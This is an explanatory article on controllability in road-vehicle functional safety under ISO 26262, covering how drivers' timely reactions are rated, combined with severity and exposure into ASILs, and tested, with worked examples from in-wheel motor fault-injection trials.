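# Human controllability: whether people can react in time to avoid harm, in vehicles and in automated AI decisions

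## What controllability means in safety engineering

In road-vehicle safety, controllability is the ability of the people involved in a dangerous situation to avoid a particular harm by reacting in time. Engineers assess it when they consider what would happen if an electronic system in a car malfunctioned. A fault that almost any driver would correct without thinking needs less protection than one that nobody could correct. Engineers also rate how badly people could be hurt and how likely they are to be in a situation where the fault could hurt them. Together, the three ratings determine how strictly the system must be engineered. The international standard for this work is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011. Engineers developed the idea for cars that a person is actively driving, and it is harder to apply when the driver only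 supervises or when there is no driver. Whether people can react in time is now also a question for AI systems that make decisions or take actions on people's behalf.

A simple example is an electric car with a separate motor inside each driven wheel. A fault can make one side of the car push harder than the other, so that the car starts to rotate, or yaw, without the driver steering. *Agonising Over ASILS* (Ellims and Monkhouse, 2018) describes this problem as it arose during the development of such motors at Protean Electric. The driver will probably react as they would to a gust of wind or a patch of standing water. They may brake, but mostly they will steer to correct the car's direction. Whether that works depends most on how hard the faulty motor pulls.

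*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) collects the ISO terms that safety engineers use for the parts of this episode. Harm means physical injury or damage to people. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by a system's malfunctioning behaviour, here the uncommanded yaw. A hazardous event is a hazard combined with an operational situation, so the same yaw is one hazardous event on an empty road at walking pace and a different one at motorway speed beside a lorry.

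Functional safety, the field to which controllability belongs, is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A risk is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in a given context, so a functionally safe system may still fail occasionally. The field's scope is fairly narrow. Ellims and Monkhouse cite US data in which vehicle defects contributed to only 2% of accidents, and nearly all of those defects were in tyres or brakes. If a system works as designed but assesses the road incorrectly, a different standard applies, ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

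### The definition and its parts

The vocabulary volume of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines controllability as how well "the persons involved" can prevent a particular harm by means of "timely reactions". The definition also allows for help from external measures. CCAM Taxonomy's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary for automated transport, uses the same wording and presents it as the current consensus.

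Controllability can only be judged against a specified harm. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, points out that an analyst can imagine many outcomes of a single hazardous event, and that even a mild event can end in death if the analyst assumes enough bad luck. The driver of the pulling car might reliably avoid oncoming traffic but still clip the kerb. A judgement about controllability therefore applies only to a particular harm in a particular situation, and it may be different for the same car and driver an hour later.

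"Timely reactions" are those people make after the trouble has started. Careful driving beforehand and luck do not count. In the ISO 26262 passage that Ellims and Monkhouse quote, the analyst estimates how likely the people at risk are to gain enough control to avoid the specific harm. A controllable event is therefore one in which most people, but perhaps not all, would avoid harm. The standard sorts these estimates into four classes, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable).

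The "persons involved" can include the driver, passengers and people near the vehicle. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of a pedestrian who jumps out of the way. Another example is the driver of the car behind, who sees brake lights come on for no reason and brakes too.

An external measure is anything separate from the system under analysis that reduces the risk the system creates. A wide hard shoulder is an example, since it gives the driver of the pulling car more room to recover. A monitoring circuit inside the faulty motor does not count, because it is part of the system under analysis.

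Many papers mention only the driver and leave out the wider group of people. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes controllability as the ability of an average driver, in suitable condition and with standard training, to avoid the harm. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) present "the timely reactions of the driver" as a quotation from the standard, although the clause they cite has "persons involved". *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) does include "others at risk".

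The mistake of counting only the driver's reactions matters little for an ordinary car, since the driver usually has the best chance of preventing harm. It matters more in a car without a driver, where the narrow wording leaves no one whose reactions count. ISO's wording still covers other people, such as a cyclist who may be able to swerve, so the analyst has to ask whether the cyclist would see the danger soon enough.

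### Time available and time needed

A reaction is timely if it takes effect before the harm becomes unavoidable. The definition leaves the underlying condition implicit, but it is easy to write down:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to choose + time to act + time for the action to take effect < time available*

The time available runs from the start of the fault to the last moment at which the person can still prevent the specified harm. The terms on the left add up to the time needed, though they can overlap, and some take almost no time in practised drivers.

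Ellims and Monkhouse start from a simpler model with three steps (perception, cognition, reaction) and then show where it fails. Responses that take less than about half a second are almost wholly automatic, with little or no deliberate thought between perception and reaction. They cite steering experiments by Neukum and colleagues in which drivers responded to an unexpected disturbance within 180 to 220 milliseconds. Braking is far more variable. Published reaction times range from 0.32 to more than 4 seconds, and some drivers in emergencies press the pedal too lightly or even release it.

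Much of the difference depends on whether the driver has already learned a response to that cue. Drivers constantly correct their heading, and they learn early to brake when the lights ahead turn red, but few ever practise an emergency. When one of the two engineers first saw an emergency-stop signal made of rapidly flashing amber lamps, working out what it meant took at least a second. The engineers write that a second or more is too long in many accidents involving a drive-train fault.

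A wind-gust study that Ellims and Monkhouse cite found a yaw-rate limit of about 2.5 degrees per second at 150 km/h. If a car pulls steadily to one side at that rate on a straight road and the driver doesn't correct it, it drifts sideways by about 0.9 × *t*² metres after *t* seconds (half the speed times the yaw rate times the time squared). The drift is 4 centimetres after 0.2 seconds, 23 centimetres after half a second, and 91 centimetres after a full second, which is roughly the gap between a centred car and the edge of a motorway lane.

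If the specified harm is a collision with a vehicle close alongside, the driver has little more than a second to react. Ellims and Monkhouse injected motor faults into a test car and estimated the driver's reaction time in 89 runs. The times fell within the half-second they expect of a reflex. In the one run they show in detail, the steering began to move about 0.2 seconds after the fault, and the correction was complete at about 0.5 seconds. A reflex that fast leaves time to spare, but a driver who had to reason out the problem would have little or no time left.

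Designers can do little about human reflexes, but they can often change how much time a fault leaves people to react. Ellims and Monkhouse regard severity and exposure as largely fixed in any one situation, so controllability is the main way to change the risk of a device failure. Monkhouse gives the example of an engine control fault that makes the car accelerate more than the driver asked. A designer can require that the excess acceleration never goes above 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than one second. The car then gains about 5 km/h of unwanted speed, which the driver can deal with by easing off the accelerator and then braking. For in-wheel motors, engineers used studies of driver response to set a limit on the difference in power between the two sides of the car, 30 kilowatts per tonne of vehicle. If the difference exceeds that limit, the electronics reduce the motor's output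 or shut it off.

ISO 26262 also defines a time limit for those electronics, which is easy to confuse with the driver's time limit. This limit, the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI), is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. A safety mechanism is a built-in function that detects a fault and brings the system to a safe state, for instance by switching off a motor. It works in time if its detection and reaction times add up to less than the FTTI. Shinde and colleagues similarly use the interval as the deadline by which a driverless vehicle's own fallback must have worked.

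The FTTI ends at the hazardous event, which is often when the driver starts to react. In the pulling car, the motor's electronics have from the electrical fault until the dangerous yaw to respond, and the driver then has until the collision becomes unavoidable. A system can therefore miss its FTTI without anyone being hurt, because a person may still prevent the harm. It can also have a long FTTI and still leave the person almost no time to react.

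A long interval between a fault and a hazardous event helps little if the person can't notice the fault until the end of it. ISO notes, for example, that a brake failure may cause no hazardous event until someone applies the brakes. If the brakes fail on an open road several minutes before the next junction, a warning lamp would let the driver use those minutes to slow down gently and stop. Without the lamp, the driver learns of the failure when the pedal does nothing, and by then nearly all the time has gone.

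### Where the idea came from

Control theory used the word first, to mean that some permitted input can steer a system from a given starting state to a given final state. Monkhouse traces this idea to Rudolf Kalman's work in the 1960s. A linear system with *n* state variables, whose state *x* changes at the rate *Ax + Bu* under an input *u*, is controllable exactly when the matrix [*B*, *AB*, …, *Aⁿ⁻¹B*] has rank *n*. The test doesn't include how fast a person can react, so a car can pass it and still be impossible for any driver to control. The word can also mean that someone outside a machine is able to intervene in what it does, which is roughly how ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification for AI systems, uses it. A stop button makes a machine controllable in this sense. The sense that matters here is that of ISO 26262, which concerns whether anyone would press the button soon enough.

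Monkhouse traces the automotive meaning to projects at the start of the 1990s in DRIVE, a European research programme on road safety and transport technology. The DRIVE researchers sorted hazardous events into five levels of controllability, ranging from nuisances that would never turn into an accident to uncontrollable events, in which no human action could bring about a good outcome. A later project called CAST used vehicle simulation to check the assumption that accidents become more likely as controllability falls, and its results correlated with the team's earlier desk-based assessment. According to the record of a follow-up safety project under DRIVE II, coordinated from Leeds, in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, an earlier DRIVE Safely document, *Towards a European Standard*, provided a philosophy for certifying such systems.

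British industry turned the idea into practical guidance through the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA), which by its own account began as a project in a UK government programme on safety-related electronics. MISRA published its *Development Guidelines For Vehicle Based Software* in 1994, when carmakers were moving engine control to software and worrying about the effects of a failure. MISRA's page *Functional safety* traces the treatment of controllability in ISO 26262 to these guidelines and to the DRIVE Safely work.

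The MISRA guidelines modelled the driver as part of a control loop, as Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020) explain in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*. The driver watches the traffic and the car, works the pedals and the wheel, sees what happens and corrects. The model implies that the driver is always paying attention, and this assumption justifies engineers in counting on the driver's ability to rescue a failing system. Monkhouse and colleagues have since extended the model to include automation that shares the driving. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic likewise required every moving vehicle to have a driver who could control it at all times.

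Monkhouse finds that the approach also assumes that switching off a failed system is usually safe enough, because the driver will adjust. None of this is an explicit premise in ISO 26262. It was a fair description of a car in 1994, and it probably explains why so many engineers read "persons involved" as "driver".

ISO adopted the MISRA guidelines almost unchanged as a technical report, *Road vehicles — Development guidelines for vehicle based software* (2000). ISO 26262 followed in 2011 as the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, and kept controllability in its scheme for classifying risk. The second edition, in 2018, extended the series to trucks, buses and motorcycles. A third edition is in development. Its vocabulary volume, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), was still a working draft in March 2026, and slides from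 an engineering company, HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), give the last quarter of 2027 as the likely publication date.

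## How controllability is rated and combined with severity and exposure

Engineers rate controllability during a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). They do this in what ISO calls the concept phase, when they know what a function is for but have not yet designed it. The HARA starts from a description of the function and ends with safety goals, each with a level of strictness.

*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Becker, Nasser and Attioui, 2020) works through all the steps for an electric car. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, sponsored the study, which follows the final draft of the standard's 2011 edition.

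### From a function to a hazardous event

The team first defines what the function does, where its boundary lies and which other systems it depends on. The standard's term for everything inside the boundary is the "item". In the accelerator study, the item covers the pedal, the control electronics and the electric powertrain. The brakes are outside it, and the analysts assume they work.

The team then lists what could go wrong. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi, 2024) describes using guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "late", "inverted" and "unintended" to do this. When the function is commanding torque from the motor, the possible malfunctions are no torque, too much torque, torque in the wrong direction and unrequested torque. Becker and colleagues did this for 18 functions and found many malfunctions, but these led to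 only seven hazards at the level of the whole car, including uncontrolled propulsion, loss of propulsion and electric shock.

Analysts then combine the hazards with driving situations. Becker and colleagues used 69 situations. They built 66 from ten variables, including speed, traffic, visibility, road surface and the presence of pedestrians. The other three concern electric shock. The analysts first listed situations from experience. They then generated every combination of the variables, which turned up situations they had missed.

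For each hazardous event that results, the team works out what crash would probably follow and rates the event's severity, exposure and controllability.

### What the classes mean

| Class number | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
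| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Severity describes the injuries people would suffer if the crash happened. An annex to the standard ties the classes to the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 0 (no injury) to 6 (untreatable or fatal). An event is S1 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing an injury at level 1 or above, S2 for level 3 or above, and S3 for level 5 or above.

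Ellims and Monkhouse found this hard to apply, because the standard does not specify whether to consider a typical crash or the worst plausible one. In the British data they cite, injuries at levels 5 and 6 make up less than 10% across all accidents, so an average crash would not reach S3. If the worst case counts, almost any fault that disturbs a moving car is S3.

Exposure describes the share of driving time people spend in the situation, or how often they meet it. By time, E4 means more than 10% of average operating time, E3 means 1% to 10%, and E2 means less than 1%. E1 has no percentage. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) reproduces the standard's examples for rating exposure by frequency. E1 situations occur less than once a year for the great majority of drivers, E2 a few times a year, E3 once a month or more for an average driver, and E4 on almost every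 drive.

Krisper warns that switching between counting occasions and counting time can change the exposure class entirely. A driver may reverse on almost every trip, which is E4 by occasions, but spend less than 1% of driving time in reverse, which is E2 by time.

The choice should depend on how the fault leads to harm. If the fault is dangerous as soon as it occurs, time is the natural measure, because harm depends on whether the car is in the situation at that moment. If the fault can stay hidden until the situation arises, as when brakes fail before anyone presses the pedal, the number of occasions matters more. The German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) publishes a catalogue of situations with suggested classes, which leaves less to the individual analyst's judgment.

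The controllability class names are too vague to apply without numbers. An event is C1 if at least 99% of drivers or other people involved can avoid the harm, C2 if 90% to 99% can, and C3 if fewer than 90% can. Ellims and Monkhouse use the same threshold for C3. C0 is for events that people handle without difficulty, such as a radio suddenly getting louder.

These percentages come from an annex that ISO labels informative, so they are guidance, not requirements. They are also more lenient than the category names suggest, since an event that one driver in twelve would fail to control still counts as "normally controllable".

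Becker and colleagues point out that the standard never defines what an average driver can do, and their own analysts disagreed about some ratings. Tests with drivers can provide evidence, but teams often rely on expert judgement. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) notes that analysts should choose the higher class when in doubt.

These judgements are difficult for language models too. *SAFARI* (2026) compares 18 model configurations with a simple fixed rule that uses only a few features of each scenario. For example, the rule assigns S3 whenever the other road user is a pedestrian or cyclist. It beat 13 of the configurations on controllability and 12 on severity, but did worse than all of them on exposure.

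### Reading off the ASIL

Once the team has chosen the severity, exposure and controllability classes, it looks up the combination in a table. The result is either an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (strictest), or QM, which means the manufacturer's ordinary quality management is enough.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
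| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

For example, *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists an airbag that fires without a crash as ASIL D, a loss of brake lights as ASIL B, and a failure of the rear lights on both sides as ASIL A.

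Each rating in the table depends on the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 corresponds to D, 9 to C, 8 to B, 7 to A, and 6 or less to QM. Only the worst class on all three scales gives a total of 10, and therefore ASIL D.

The pattern is a way to read the table. The standard does not give it as a formula, although some papers describe the addition as the method itself. The pattern also fails if any class is zero. An event rated S3, E4 and C0 adds up to 7 but receives no ASIL, because people can generally control it. *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, 2021) states this exception.

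Adding the numbers is still a quick way to catch mistakes. In the accelerator study's rating tables, one car-park event at S3, E3 and C2 is rated ASIL A, although the total is 8 and the lookup table gives B. One overtaking event with a total of 9 is rated B instead of C. Neither error affects the study's result, because other events give the same hazard a D rating.

Every hazardous event with an ASIL needs a safety goal, a requirement for the whole vehicle that defines what must not happen. Similar events can share a goal, which takes the highest of their ASILs. The first goal in the accelerator study, rated ASIL D, is to prevent or limit uncontrolled acceleration above a certain rate for longer than a certain time. Becker and colleagues leave both values for the manufacturer to set.

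### Why each step is roughly a factor of ten

The addition works because the scales behave roughly like logarithms, as Krisper notes. For a given kind of injury, a simple model of the risk is:

*rate of harm = malfunction rate × share of time in the situation × share of people who fail to avoid the harm*

Each step up in exposure, measured by time, multiplies the second factor by about ten. Each step up in controllability class also multiplies the third factor by about ten, since about 1% of people or fewer fail to avoid harm at C1, 1% to 10% at C2, and more than 10% at C3. After either step, the malfunction rate must fall by a factor of ten to keep the rate of harm constant, and the ASIL rises by one level.

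Some of the standard's failure rates follow this pattern. If a component has a record in service, engineers can sometimes rely on it instead of repeating the full development process. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* lists the highest incident rates they may accept in that case: 1,000 failures per billion hours for ASIL A, 100 for B, 10 for C and 1 for D.

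Suppose drivers spend 20% of their time in a situation and half could not control the fault. At the ASIL D rate of one malfunction per billion hours, the model gives one harmful event per ten billion hours. If only 5% could not control the fault, the controllability rating falls from C3 to C2, and the ASIL C rate of ten malfunctions per billion hours gives the same rate of harm.

The factor of ten is much less exact elsewhere. The severity scale does not imply that an S3 injury is ten times as bad as an S2 injury. When exposure is rated by how often a situation occurs, the steps are uneven. The step from three times a year to once a month is a factor of four, but the step from once a month to twice a day is a factor of about 60. The standard's targets for random hardware failures are 10 per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 for both C and B, so there is no step between B and C. Software has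 no comparable failure rate, because its errors come mostly from mistakes in requirements and code.

The classes are wide even where the steps between them are regular. An event near the top of both the E3 and C2 bands can be about 80 times as risky as one near the bottom of both. Yet an event that 98.9% of drivers can control gets a higher controllability class than one that 99.1% can control. Krisper objects to adding ranks at all, because ranks show which item is higher but not by how much. De Gelder and colleagues add that a scale with five outcomes reflects only large changes in risk. The factor of ten probably explains the shape of the table, but it isn't a sound basis for calculating how many people a fault will injure.

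### One fault at three levels of controllability

Suppose an electric car in town traffic starts to drive forward although the driver has not touched the accelerator. Many people drive in town on almost every trip, so exposure is E4. The car could kill a pedestrian, so severity is S3. In the table, the event is then rated ASIL B if controllability is C1, ASIL C if it is C2, and ASIL D if it is C3.

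Which class applies depends largely on how hard the car accelerates. Say the car is standing *d* metres from someone on a crossing and gains speed at *a* metres per second squared. Full braking can slow it at *b* metres per second squared even while the motor pushes. To stop in time, the driver must be braking fully within

*t* = √(2*d* / (*a*(1 + *a*/*b*))) seconds.

With a gap of 3 metres and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the driver has 2.3 seconds to start braking if the unwanted acceleration is 1 metre per second squared, 1.2 seconds if it is 3, and 0.7 seconds if it is 6. Drivers' braking reactions vary widely, so stronger acceleration would leave many more of them unable to stop in time. These figures don't show at what acceleration 99% or 90% of drivers would succeed.

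A change of ASIL affects much of the later work because the level determines how rigorous development must be, including which testing techniques engineers use and what they must document (*An Analysis of ISO 26262*, 2017). Krisper writes that moving a borderline case from D to C halves the development effort, but gives no data. If moving from C to B also halved the effort, the C1 version of the runaway car would need a quarter of the effort of the C3 version.

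Each requirement that engineers derive from a safety goal inherits the goal's ASIL. If several programs run on one control unit, all of them must meet the highest ASIL among them, unless the engineers can show that the lower-rated programs cannot interfere with the higher-rated ones.

Engineers can ease this by splitting a requirement between redundant parts. Lohn gives the example of two independent ASIL B components that together meet ASIL D. The parts must not share a cause of failure, and Krisper warns that such redundancy is itself very expensive.

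### Why the likelihood of the malfunction does not count

None of the three ratings covers how likely the malfunction is. The analyst assumes that it has happened and considers what would follow. Kugler Maag stresses that exposure is the chance of being in a situation where the fault would matter, not how often the fault occurs. The standard's definition, quoted in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), also refers to the operational situation. People easily confuse exposure with the frequency of the fault. Abbaspour and colleagues, for example, describe exposure as the likelihood of the hazard itself.

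Some engineers think the ratings are too strict because they leave out how likely the hazard is to occur. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) reports ASIL C for some events, mostly because cars spend so much time on highways and city roads. It argues that analysts should also consider how rarely the hazard occurs, since unnecessarily high ratings add cost, complexity and development time.

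This argument is partly compatible with the standard, because driving fast on a city road is uncommon and a lower exposure class can reflect that. But the rarity of the fault can't justify a lower ASIL, because the ASIL helps determine how rare the fault must be. A team that lowered the ASIL because its controller seldom fails would be cutting back the work that keeps such failures rare. There is also usually no finished controller to measure during the HARA.

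Counting a safety mechanism when rating controllability creates a similar problem. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* explains that analysts should assess the item without its internal safety mechanisms. Suppose the runaway car would accelerate at 6 metres per second squared, which the team rates as C3. The car also has a monitor that cuts the motor's power after 0.2 seconds, so when the monitor works, the car gains only about 4 km/h. An analyst who counts the monitor might rate the event C1 and arrive at ASIL B.

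The engineers then present the monitor as the safety measure that meets the goal, and they build it to ASIL B. They have counted it twice, once to argue that the car needs less protection and again as the protection itself. If the monitor fails, the driver faces the original C3 event, and the only safeguard was built to a lower level than that event requires. The sound procedure is to rate the event without the monitor, which gives ASIL D, and then develop the monitor to that level or divide the requirement between independent parts.

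Abbaspour and colleagues define controllability as the ability of "the driver or system" to prevent or reduce the hazard, which could lead an analyst to count the item's own safety mechanisms by mistake. The boundary that the team drew around the item at the start determines which functions the analyst may count. In the accelerator study, the brakes are outside the item, so the analyst can assume that the driver has them. But the item includes a brake-throttle override, which reduces the motor's torque if the driver presses both pedals, so the analyst should consider whether the driver could stop the car without it. If the motor is physically too weak to accelerate the car quickly, the analyst can count that limit, because it doesn't depend on a safety mechanism.

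### Whether splitting situations lowers the ASIL

Exposure depends on how narrowly the analyst describes a situation, so dividing a situation into narrower ones can lower the ASIL without making anything safer. Ellims and Monkhouse call this "salami slicing". Suppose people spend 30% of their driving time in town traffic. A fault there rated S3, E4 and C3 is ASIL D. If the analyst divides town traffic by weather, daylight and traffic density into six situations of 5% each, exposure falls to E3 and the result is ASIL C. With forty situations of 0.75% each, it falls to E2 and the result is ASIL B.

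Giving the safety goal the highest ASIL among its events does not solve the problem, because that ASIL still reflects only one of forty small slices. The analyst would have to add the slices together, and the lookup table has no step for that. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* also notes that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require quantifying the whole system's net risk.

The standard requires analysts to make sure that the level of detail does not lower the ASIL inappropriately, and it suggests combining similar situations. A reviewer can check whether each split changes the severity (S) or controllability (C) rating. If forty situations have the same S and C for the same harm, the analyst should count them as one and add up the time spent in them. A split that changes either rating reflects a real difference in risk.

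In the accelerator study, Becker and colleagues rate uncontrolled propulsion in heavy, stop-and-go city traffic as S1, E4 and C2 (ASIL A) when there are hardly any pedestrians, and as S3, E3 and C2 (ASIL B) when pedestrians are present. Treating all of this driving as a single S3 situation would have kept E4 and resulted in ASIL C. The split is reasonable, because a low-speed collision between cars is much less dangerous than running over a pedestrian.

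They also separate driving among pedestrians in good conditions from the same driving with poor visibility and a slippery road. Severity and controllability are the same in both, but exposure falls to E2 in the bad conditions, which lowers the ASIL to A. That split is harder to defend, though combining the two situations would probably still give E3 and ASIL B.

None of these choices affects the final level for uncontrolled propulsion. That level is ASIL D because the fault could destabilise the car at 100 to 130 km/h, a situation the analysts rate S3, E4 and C3. They split this situation into light and heavy traffic, but each still takes up enough driving time to be E4.

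Splitting can also be legitimate when it separates the people at risk. Ellims and Monkhouse consider a fault on a fast motorway in fine weather. Exposure is E4 for the people in the car, but cyclists are so unlikely to be there that E0 or E1 may be right for harm to them. Ellims and Monkhouse are unsure how far an analyst should take such splitting.

Becker and colleagues propose another kind of split, for features that work only in some situations. For example, a hill-holder, which stops a car from rolling back on a slope, operates only when the car is stationary. They rate uncontrolled propulsion from a standstill ASIL B because they assume the car hits something before it reaches high speed, and they suggest that such a feature need not meet the ASIL D rating of the wider hazard.

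A numerical method would avoid most of the problem. De Gelder and colleagues propose estimating from driving data how often a car meets each type of scenario, simulating how the system responds, and calculating the expected number of injuries. Expected injuries can be added across scenarios, so dividing one scenario into forty does not change the total. The method requires suitable driving data and a model of the system that engineers can simulate, and a team may have neither at its first HARA.

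## How a controllability rating is tested with drivers

A controllability class is a claim about how many people would avoid the harm. C2, for example, means that at least 90% would. Engineers can support such a claim with expert judgement, existing data on how drivers react, or a test in which drivers experience the fault on a track or in a simulator. ISO 26262 requires a rationale for every rating, but Ellims and Monkhouse found it unclear how to build the evidence for that rationale. The standard has a table of example situations, each with an action that would avoid the harm. Twelve of the 14 actions are to keep to the intended path or to brake.

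Much of the practical guidance comes from RESPONSE, a series of European projects on advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), such as adaptive cruise control. Before the projects began in 1998, according to RESPONSE, manufacturers had no clear targets for how drivers should interact with such systems. The third project, RESPONSE 3, produced a voluntary code, which the European carmakers' association released as the *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009). According to a blog post, *ADAS Code of Practice* (2018), the code puts so much weight on controllability because the safety argument for driver assistance usually depends on the driver being able to take control if the system malfunctions.

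RESPONSE 3 allows three ways to give final proof of controllability. A panel of experts from several disciplines can decide, the company can run a test with "naive subjects" (ordinary drivers with no inside knowledge of the system), or the development team can recommend sign-off itself, which is the least independent option because the team built the system.

### Reasoning from what drivers already do

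An expert who rates a fault must predict how an ordinary driver would respond to it. The 1994 MISRA guidelines list factors to consider, including the driver's reaction time, attentiveness, experience and workload, and how easily the driver can recognise the situation. Ellims and Monkhouse turn this kind of list into questions about a specific fault.

An expert rating controllability should ask whether a normal driving response would be enough. The British roadworthiness test passes cars whose brakes pull up to 25% harder on one side than on the other, so drivers already correct some sideways pull without regarding it as an emergency. The expert should also ask whether the response requires thought, as shifting a moving car into neutral does but steering and braking may not. Other questions are which senses would reveal the fault and whether the driver's learned response is the right one.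 When the front wheels lose grip on ice, an inexperienced driver may turn the steering wheel further, which makes the slide worse.

Researchers can answer some of these questions with published reaction times if the cue and the response are the same as in the fault under study. The time drivers take to brake at a red light is of little use for estimating how long they would take to work out why the car is accelerating by itself.

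### How engineers build a driver test

A test needs a way to trigger the fault on command, drivers who do not expect it, a scenario in which the fault could cause harm, and a rule for deciding which drivers coped.

Engineers can produce the fault without breaking a component by programming the car to behave as it would after the failure, for instance by commanding the wrong torque from one motor. This technique, called fault injection, lets them repeat the same fault with every driver, vary its size and cancel it if the test becomes dangerous.

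The drivers should not have helped develop the system, and they should not know when the fault will occur or what it will be. A given fault surprises a driver only once. If the team wants fresh reactions from 20 drivers in each of ten scenarios, it needs 200 people. Galaske, Farid and Bengler note in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability of Advanced Driver Assistance* that the number of situations to test grows combinatorially, especially when several assistance systems can interact.

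The scenario must give the driver a chance to recognise the danger and avoid it. If the danger isn't visible yet, a driver may reasonably do nothing, and if it appears too late, nobody could avoid it. The useful part of the test runs from the moment a driver could recognise the danger to the last moment when steering or braking would still work. The test can stop there, so it doesn't need a real collision.

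The pass criterion is hard to choose. In the in-wheel motor project, Ellims and Monkhouse had to decide whether "dangerous" meant the point at which an accident could happen or the point at which the driver felt in danger. A car that leaves its lane harms nobody until it hits something, but they set the limit at the edge of the car's own lane, partly because public confidence in a new technology can suffer long before anyone is hurt.

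A pass-or-fail criterion also doesn't measure partial success. A driver who brakes late and hits the car ahead at 10 km/h instead of 40 fails the test, although the injuries would probably be much lighter. Ellims and Monkhouse point out that ISO 26262 has no concept of partial control. Controllability depends on avoiding the specified harm, so an analyst could treat the lighter crash as a different harm with its own ratings, but would need more than the test result to assign them.

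The choice between a track and a simulator depends partly on the fault. A simulator is safer and gives every driver the same traffic and weather. But drivers notice a sudden yaw through their sense of balance and the movement of their bodies, and a stationary simulator provides neither cue. Without these cues, a fault could seem harder to control than it would be on the road. Drivers could also be bolder in a simulator because they know they cannot be hurt.

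Some tests look for the limit of what drivers can control instead of checking a finished design. *Controllability of Active Steering System Hazards* (2006) describes assessing controllability at two stages of a project. Early on, the team uses a worst-case estimate. Later, it needs to know how far the road wheels can deviate from the angle the driver wants, and for how long, before drivers lose control. Engineers can turn that limit directly into a requirement for the electronics.

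### The in-wheel motor tests

The in-wheel motor project needed a limit of this kind. A torque fault in one wheel changes the car's speed and makes it yaw. Powertrain engineers understood the change in speed fairly well but knew less about the yaw, so Ellims and Monkhouse looked for other things that turn a car unexpectedly. They found little useful work on standing water, apart from evidence that water 1.5 inches deep can slow a car at about 1 g, as hard as an emergency stop on a good road.

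Research on crosswinds was more informative. Wierwille and colleagues had measured how fast drivers steer against sudden gusts in a moving-base simulator, and the reactions were quick and seemed natural. The main advance came from Neukum and colleagues, who studied faults in superposition steering, a system that can add its own steering angle to the driver's. When the added angle was wrong, drivers reacted by reflex in about 0.2 seconds.

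Neukum's team also determined the highest yaw rate that drivers could tolerate, and the limit appeared to hold for different types of vehicle. MacAdam and colleagues found a similar limit in their wind-gust study, the 2.5 degrees per second at 150 km/h mentioned earlier. Since a gust and a steering error have little in common mechanically, drivers' tolerance probably depends on how the car moves rather than on what caused the movement. If so, engineers could apply the limit to a faulty motor too.

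Ellims and Monkhouse then checked this in a four-wheel-drive Brabus weighing about 2,300 kilograms, which they fitted with Protean's motors. They injected torque faults and recorded the steering angle, steering-wheel torque and yaw rate. The 89 runs produced the reflex-speed reactions described earlier.

Ellims and Monkhouse's published trace of a fault at the left front wheel shows a spike in steering-wheel torque, because a fault at a front wheel tugs at the steering. Some of the earliest steering movement could therefore come from the motor and not from the driver. Rear-wheel faults do not tug at the steering, yet they found no significant difference in reaction time between front-wheel and rear-wheel faults after excluding times below 0.1 seconds. The size of the fault made no apparent difference either. This suggests that the tug explains little of the result, and that drivers react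 to the motion of the car even when they feel no tug.

The team also compared the car's yaw with Neukum's limit. The measurements and a simulation of a similar vehicle showed that a torque error of 600 newton-metres brought the car to the limit. The electronics therefore have to keep the error below that level or remove it quickly.

These are good reasons to think that people correct a moderate sideways pull by reflex, but weaker evidence for a particular controllability class. Ellims and Monkhouse do not say who the drivers were, how many took part or whether they expected a fault, and they call the results initial. A driver who has already been through a dozen faults is also no longer unprepared for one. The runs measured how soon people reacted, whereas a controllability class depends on how many avoid the harm.

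### Why braking is less predictable

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3 metres in the 0.2 seconds before a reflexive steering correction begins. Braking reactions take from 0.32 to more than 4 seconds, so the car may travel 4 metres, or 56 metres or more, before the driver touches the pedal.

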